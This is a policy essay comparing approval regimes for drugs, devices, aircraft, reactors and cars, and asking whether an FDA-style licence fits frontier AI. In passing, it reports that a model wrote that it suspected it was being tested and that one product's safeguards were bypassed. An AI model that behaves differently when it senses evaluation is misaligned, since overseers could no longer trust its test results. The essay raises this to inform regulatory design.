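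If the department used an export letter like the one Anthropic received to stop someone from publishing weights, the letter would be harder to defend on free-speech grounds than the 90-day rule. It would have no end date and little court review, which were the main defects the *Bernstein* majority found in the encryption rules.

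## How other industries approve products, and whether the model fits AI

American courts distrust laws that require a license to speak, but for decades Congress has required official approval to sell a new drug, fly an airliner or run a nuclear reactor. Supporters of approval for AI models usually point to one of these systems, most often the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) drug reviews. The systems differ a lot in what officials approve and who does the testing, and some products, such as new cars, can be sold without official safety approval.

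Approval requirements have often followed disasters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) traces mandatory drug approval to a sulfanilamide medicine that killed over 100 people in 1937. It traces the later requirement to prove that a drug works to the thalidomide tragedy of 1957 to 1961. In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders backed the first federal law, the Air Commerce Act of 1926, because they thought airplanes couldn't reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards. Much tougher standards followed accidents such as the 1956 crash over the Grand Canyon.

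### New drugs

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines until an FDA approval is in effect. The company does the testing, first in laboratories and animals and then in people.

FDA controls drug trials in people separately from drug sales. A company may start a trial 30 days after FDA receives its plan, unless FDA imposes a "clinical hold", for example because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the volunteers. FDA must explain a hold in writing and respond within 30 days to any request to lift it. This is preclearance, because the trial may begin if FDA does not act, but FDA can block it before it starts. The later approval for sale is an ordinary license.

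To get that license, the company needs "substantial evidence" that the drug does what its label claims. The statute defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug works. FDA used to want two such trials. Congress has allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and FDA's leaders made that the default in February 2026, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. The drug's benefits must also outweigh its risks. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), FDA notes that a riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit.

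The statute gives FDA 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, but FDA and the company can agree to a longer period. In practice, FDA works to targets it negotiated with the industry, set out in *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*. After a 60-day filing period, it aims to decide 90 percent of standard applications for novel drugs within 10 months and 90 percent of priority ones within 6 months. A company can therefore expect an answer about 12 months after applying, or 8 months with priority. FDA reported that it was meeting both targets in every case in fiscal 2025. If FDA misses a target, the company still can't sell the drug until FDA approves it.

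The FDA's review fee is a small part of the cost of a new drug. The fee for an application with clinical data is $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, from 2021, cites estimates ranging from under $1 billion to over $2 billion per new drug, including the cost of failed drugs and of tying up money for years. Development often takes a decade or more, and the FDA approves about 12 percent of the drugs that enter clinical trials.

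A company needs further approval for a new use or a major manufacturing change. FDA can withdraw an approval after a hearing, and the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend one immediately if there is an "imminent hazard" to public health. If FDA rejects an application, the company has 60 days to appeal directly to a federal appeals court.

### Medical devices

The maker of a moderate-risk device usually files a premarket notification, which the industry calls a 510(k) after a section of the drug and device statute. The maker must file it at least 90 days before selling the device, as Norden and Rosecrans (2022) explain. The word "notification" is misleading because, according to FDA, the maker can't sell the device until the agency issues an order finding it "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A 510(k) therefore meets all four parts of the test for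 prior approval, although FDA calls the result clearance rather than approval.

A device is substantially equivalent if it has the same intended use as the older device and is at least as safe and effective. According to its *510(k) Submission Process*, FDA aims to decide within 90 "FDA days", which exclude time when the file is on hold for more information. The standard fee is $28,653.

A new device with no equivalent falls automatically into the highest-risk class. Unless FDA moves it to a lower class through a procedure called De Novo, it needs full approval, which requires reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. FDA's target for full approval is 180 FDA days, or 320 if it consults an outside panel. The fee is $636,732, over 20 times the fee for a clearance.

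Comparing a product with an older one is quick, but it can miss what is new. In 2005 FDA cleared an all-metal artificial hip made by DePuy without requiring a clinical trial. DePuy recalled the hip worldwide in 2010, after an unusually large share of patients needed a second operation.

### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues three certificates. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate lets a company build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft, which can't legally fly without one.

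The maker of a large airliner has to show that any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing is "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance treats as roughly one in a billion per flight hour. The FAA estimates that approving a new design typically takes five to nine years, and approving an amended one takes three to five. The FAA has no fixed deadline, but an application for an airliner lapses after five years unless the FAA extends it.

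Aircraft makers do nearly all the testing. The law also lets the FAA delegate the checking to qualified private individuals. At a large maker, most of them are employees paid by the company, and they approve designs and test results on the FAA's behalf.

A maker that significantly changes a certified design needs an amended or supplemental certificate, or a new one if the change is very extensive. If an unsafe condition turns up later, the FAA can order every owner to fix it.

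### How delegation failed on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing applied in 2012 to amend the 737's 1967 type certificate, and the FAA approved the 737 MAX in March 2017. The new plane's larger engines changed how it handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated it was too high.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for unusual high-speed maneuvers. During development, it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing, and the agency's key engineers didn't fully understand the change. The FAA also agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's work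 was adequate.

In a 2012 Boeing simulator session, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed a response within about four seconds. A House committee found in 2020 that at least four of the employees who represented the FAA at Boeing knew about the session and didn't report it to the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

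A 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes fly while Boeing worked on the software. A second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the plane three days later, for 20 months. In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems, gave the FAA the power to approve their individual employees who act on its behalf, and limited what the FAA can delegate before reviewing a design's critical features.

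Delegation can work, since airliners had become very safe under it. But it works only if the regulator understands the product well enough to know which parts to check itself, and is told when those parts change. An AI regulator could easily face the same problem. A developer might give a model new tools or loosen its safeguards after the official tests, much as Boeing expanded MCAS, and the people who understood the change best would work for the developer.

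### Nuclear reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission traditionally approves a reactor twice, with a construction permit to build it and an operating license to load fuel and run it. Since 1989, companies have been able to apply for both at once. The applicant analyzes what could go wrong, and the commission's staff check the analysis and inspect the site. The legal standard is "adequate protection" of public health and safety. Engineers also use numerical benchmarks, such as a chance of core damage below one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

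Nuclear licensing is slow and expensive. NuScale spent over $500 million preparing its application for a small reactor design, filed it at the end of 2016 and got final certification in January 2023. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 for a license for two large reactors and got it in 2012. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024 at a total cost of around $35 billion, most of it for construction. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set a deadline of no more than 18 months for deciding on a new reactor.

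The owner of a nuclear plant can make some changes without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval. The plant's staff evaluate each change by asking eight questions, including whether it would increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. If the answer to any of them is yes, the owner needs a license amendment. The commission's resident inspectors, who work at the plant full time, can check these evaluations.

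### Cars

American carmakers certify their own cars against the federal safety standards and can start selling them without waiting for government approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration later buys and tests some of them. A maker that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days and fix the cars for free, and the agency can order a recall if the maker refuses. Fines for a related series of violations can reach about $139 million.

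In the European Union, a national authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold. A designated laboratory first tests the vehicle or watches the maker's tests. The approval is valid in every member state. The maker then certifies that each car matches the approved type. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per car.

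Cars are safe under both systems, which suggests that approval before sale isn't essential when the standards are clear. American law requires vehicle standards to be objective, so that a manufacturer can test whether a car complies. Self-certification depends on objective standards more than licensing does, because a licensing official can use judgment where no good test exists.

| Product | What officials approve | Who tests | Legal standard | Official clock | Typical cost or time | When the product changes |
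|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | The drug, its label and its manufacture | The company | Substantial evidence that it works, with benefits above risks | 10 months, or 6 with priority, after a 60-day filing period | Under $1 billion to over $2 billion, often a decade or more | Approval for new uses and major manufacturing changes |
| Device, by clearance | Equivalence to an existing device | The maker | At least as safe and effective as the older device | 90 FDA days | $28,653 fee, plus testing | New clearance for significant changes, unless an agreed plan covers them |
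| Device, by full approval | The device itself | The maker | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | 180 FDA days, or 320 with a panel | $636,732 fee, plus trials | Further approval, unless an agreed plan covers the change |
| Airliner | The design, its production and each aircraft | The maker, with some employees acting for the FAA | Compliance with detailed airworthiness rules | No fixed deadline | 5 to 9 years for a new design | Amended or new certificate for significant changes |
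| Reactor | Construction, then operation | The applicant, with checks by the commission | Adequate protection of the public | 18 months at most, under the 2025 order | Over $500 million to prepare one recent design application | License amendment if the change fails any of eight criteria |
| Car, United States | Nothing before sale | The maker, with later government checks | Objective federal safety standards | None | No approval fee | The maker certifies the changed car |
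| Car, European Union | The vehicle type | A designated laboratory, or the maker under its supervision | EU and UN technical rules | Depends on the national authority | Varies | Extension of the approval, or a new one |

### Approving updates in advance

Developers keep changing their AI models, which is an obvious objection to approving them. FDA already has a way to handle such changes for medical devices that use AI. Congress authorized it in section 515C, and the agency's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

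With its application, the maker can submit a plan that lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again. According to the FDA staff webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), the change must be in the plan, the maker must follow the agreed method, and the new version must reach the agreed level of performance. Otherwise the maker has to work out whether it needs a new authorization, and it usually will.

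Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from a new scanner, as long as the software still catches at least 95 percent of strokes in a fixed test. If the retrained version catches 96 percent, the company can release it that day. The company can't use the plan to release a version that catches 94 percent, or to make the software look for tumors.

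The approach is harder to apply to generative AI, which can answer almost any question in many different ways. Digital Health Insights reported that an FDA discussion paper said methods designed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for generative AI. One idea is to treat the software more like a doctor, with a sort of board exam before it starts work and continued checks afterward. Another problem, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, is that the company behind the underlying general-purpose model may update it when the device maker hasn't planned any change.

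A similar plan for a frontier model could cover routine repairs. For example, a plan could have required the new classifier that Anthropic trained for Fable 5 in June 2026 to block a set share of attacks without blocking too many harmless requests. A plan couldn't cover a new generation of models, since nobody knows in detail what those models will be able to do. A regulator could reasonably approve each generation and leave most updates to a plan.

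### What a drug has that an AI model lacks

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether FDA-style approval would suit AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which the government requires a minimum of experiments and bases a license at least partly on the results. They concluded that simply copying this system would suit frontier AI badly, because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms, the harms may spread from one system or user to others, and several companies may share in building and deploying one model. They did not reject approval altogether, and thought regulators could overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

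Defining the product is a real problem, but probably the easiest to solve. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so a regulator would have to approve the combination of a model, its safeguards and its tools. Device clearance suggests a shortcut for companies that are catching up, which could show that a new model is no more dangerous than one already on sale. The shortcut wouldn't help the leading company, whose model needs review because there is nothing comparable.

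The lack of a measurable standard is a much more serious problem. The FDA assesses a drug for a particular disease in particular patients, and it can accept serious side effects in a cancer drug that it would never accept in a headache pill. A general-purpose model has no set list of uses to assess. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes clinical research and aviation as useful but imperfect analogies, partly because people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard. Aircraft engineers can estimate a one-in-a-billion failure rate from data on parts, but there is no comparable data on how often a model will help someone attack a power grid.

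Testing alone can't easily supply the missing number. If testers try a model on *n* random requests and see no failure, they can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, they would need about three million clean trials. The result would be informative only if real requests resembled the test requests, and attackers deliberately look for unusual ones. Thousands of hours of testing didn't prevent the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. A drug trial can also miss a rare side effect, but patients don't deliberately try to trigger one.

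A model can also respond to signs that it is being tested, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior in use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested.

Under drug law, the FDA must refuse an application if it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. An AI regulator that applied this rule strictly might have to refuse every frontier model. If it applied the rule loosely, it would have the kind of discretion over approvals that worries critics of licensing.

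A regulator also needs staff who can judge the evidence. FDA has had decades to build expertise, and it expects its drug program to collect about $1.5 billion in fees in fiscal 2027. Money might be the smaller problem for AI. If Congress charged $10 million for each of 20 frontier models a year, an AI agency would collect $200 million, and a company spending billions of dollars on a model could afford the fee. Hiring would be harder, because the agency would compete for staff with the companies it regulates. The FAA approved the 737 MAX without fully understanding flight-control software that Boeing's engineers understood better, and that software contributed to two fatal crashes.

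Finally, the harm has to be serious enough to justify the delay. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that a new model would cause $1 trillion of damage, and that a review would catch the danger half the time. The review then prevents $500 million of expected damage. If people lose $100 million for every month they can't use the model, the review is worth a delay of up to five months. These numbers are invented, and other plausible numbers could easily give five days or five years, which is one reason the two sides fail to address each other's arguments.

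If officials can stop a model after release, requiring approval beforehand only prevents the damage that would happen before they act. That damage might be small for a hosted model, though a single cyberattack could do a lot of harm in a few hours.

### The case for an agency like FDA

The simplest argument is that companies should have to prove their products safe. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI, called for an FDA-style system in October 2026, according to *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026). He said that convincing the FDA takes about a billion dollars' worth of work and that AI should face at least a similar requirement, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported. Most of a drug's cost comes from research, trials and failed candidates, so an AI review would probably cost far less. But Hinton's main point, that companies should bear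 the burden of proof, doesn't depend on the cost.

The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* similarly argues that approval before sale adds friction and makes companies responsible for vetting what they sell. In its earlier summary of lessons from the FDA, the AI Now Institute (2024) emphasized that requiring companies to produce evidence also helped create a field of expertise on drugs around the agency. Few outsiders can study a frontier model closely, so a regulator that demanded the same kind of evidence might improve the tests that approval depends on. This is one of the better answers to the complaint that AI testing is too immature for licensing, although decisions in the first few years would still rest on weak tests.

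Under the scheme in Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024), the largest AI projects would need approval before a big training run and again before deployment. Salvador accepts that it would be hard to specify when a model is ready for deployment and to test for this reliably, and argues that some of the groundwork is urgent if such a system is to work within a few years. Mark and Scher (2025) like that the drug approval process involves the regulator at each stage, because this makes late surprises less likely. They also warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI.

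### The case against it

Opponents' first objection is that approval would take too long. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that AI models are often released and superseded within 10 to 15 months. A standard drug review takes about 12 months including the filing period, so a model could be out of date by the time an AI regulator approved it. This is a strong argument against copying FDA's timetable, but a much weaker one against a 30-day review like the one FDA conducts before clinical trials.

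The same article argues that a pre-approval system would hold back many valuable uses of a general-purpose model because of a few dangerous ones, and that the delay could do more harm than delaying a medical treatment. The Center for Data Innovation accepts that the worries about hacking are legitimate but considers mandatory approval the wrong response. Holding back a model that can find software flaws delays defenders as well as attackers, but a regulator could address this by giving defenders access before general approval.

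AI medical devices give some idea of how approval requirements can keep products off the market. RealClearHealth's *The FDA’s AI Double-Talk* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a review in which 97 percent of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and 8 percent in the United States. In another review, FDA had authorized one of 26 AI devices for digital pathology that were on sale in Europe and Britain. These figures don't show how many of the devices unavailable in the United States work well, and some makers may have applied in Europe first.

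Other opponents worry that politics would influence approvals. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an AI version of the FDA would probably punish companies the administration dislikes, and that the risk is especially high for a product people use to express themselves. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this concern hard to dismiss. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wants independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. Drug law offers partial protection, because a rejected company can go straight to an appeals court, where the government has to defend its decision on a written record. A new AI statute might omit this protection, as the export-control act mostly does.

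Some of the interest has moved to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and inspects them under government supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might soon agree on something similar. FINRA supervises firms and the people who work for them rather than approving each trade. An AI version could avoid delaying each model's release, but its members would be the companies it was supposed to control.

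The case for copying FDA's full drug review is weak, because AI lacks the stable standard and predictive tests that make the long wait worthwhile. There is a much stronger case for borrowing parts of FDA's system, such as a short review with a deadline, a written reason for any hold and a plan for later updates. These would address many of the objections about delay, though not the ones about politics.

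### Which industry each AI proposal resembles

Under the MONITOR Act, private testers would evaluate AI models and the government would decide whether to approve them. This is closer to European car approval than to the FDA's process, although people describe licensing as an "FDA for AI". But European laboratories test cars against detailed technical rules, and AI testers would have few such rules.

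The July version of the FRONTIER Act most resembles American car regulation, because the government steps in only after finding a danger. One difference is that American carmakers don't need outside verifiers. The main difference is that a developer would largely write its own safety framework, while a carmaker has to meet government standards. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models also roughly resemble American car regulation.

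The SAFE AI Act draft has more in common with nuclear regulation because it includes government standards, evaluators inside the company, and control over development as well as release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes hazard levels for AI modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities, with safeguards for each level and independent examiners inside the companies. The weak point is again measurement. Hazard is harder to measure for an AI model than for a nuclear facility, where it depends largely on the amount of dangerous material, which officials can weigh.

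A permit for training would resemble a reactor's construction permit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests introducing the requirement in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a safety case (a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe), as nuclear operators already do, and eventually perhaps need approval. But a reactor's designers know roughly how much power it will produce before it is built, while an AI developer can only estimate what a model will be able to do before training it.

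The White House's voluntary review looks a little like the 30 days before a clinical trial, without FDA's power to impose a hold.

None of these industries has a good equivalent of published weights, which nobody can take back. A carmaker can usually find the owner of a recalled car and repair it, and a drug company can remove a drug from pharmacies. People who download weights can also remove the safeguards, so a regulator would have to judge the most dangerous version of the model that a skilled user could make. The FDA would face a similar task if any patient could easily turn an approved pill into a different drug.

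The other gap is use inside the company. A car that never leaves the test track is little danger to the public, but a developer can use an unreleased model to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. The MONITOR Act's license for release wouldn't cover this. Drug law is a better guide here than car law, since it controls the first use in people years before any sale. Lorica (2026), who is skeptical of new regulation, finds in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* that requiring an evaluation before a model helps develop the next one is practical in principle, but asks who would set the criteria and decide whether the model is safe enough. It is also hard to say when a model is first used, because developers run it repeatedly during training to check its progress. A reactor, by contrast, can't run until its operators load the fuel, which gives officials a clear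 moment to inspect it.
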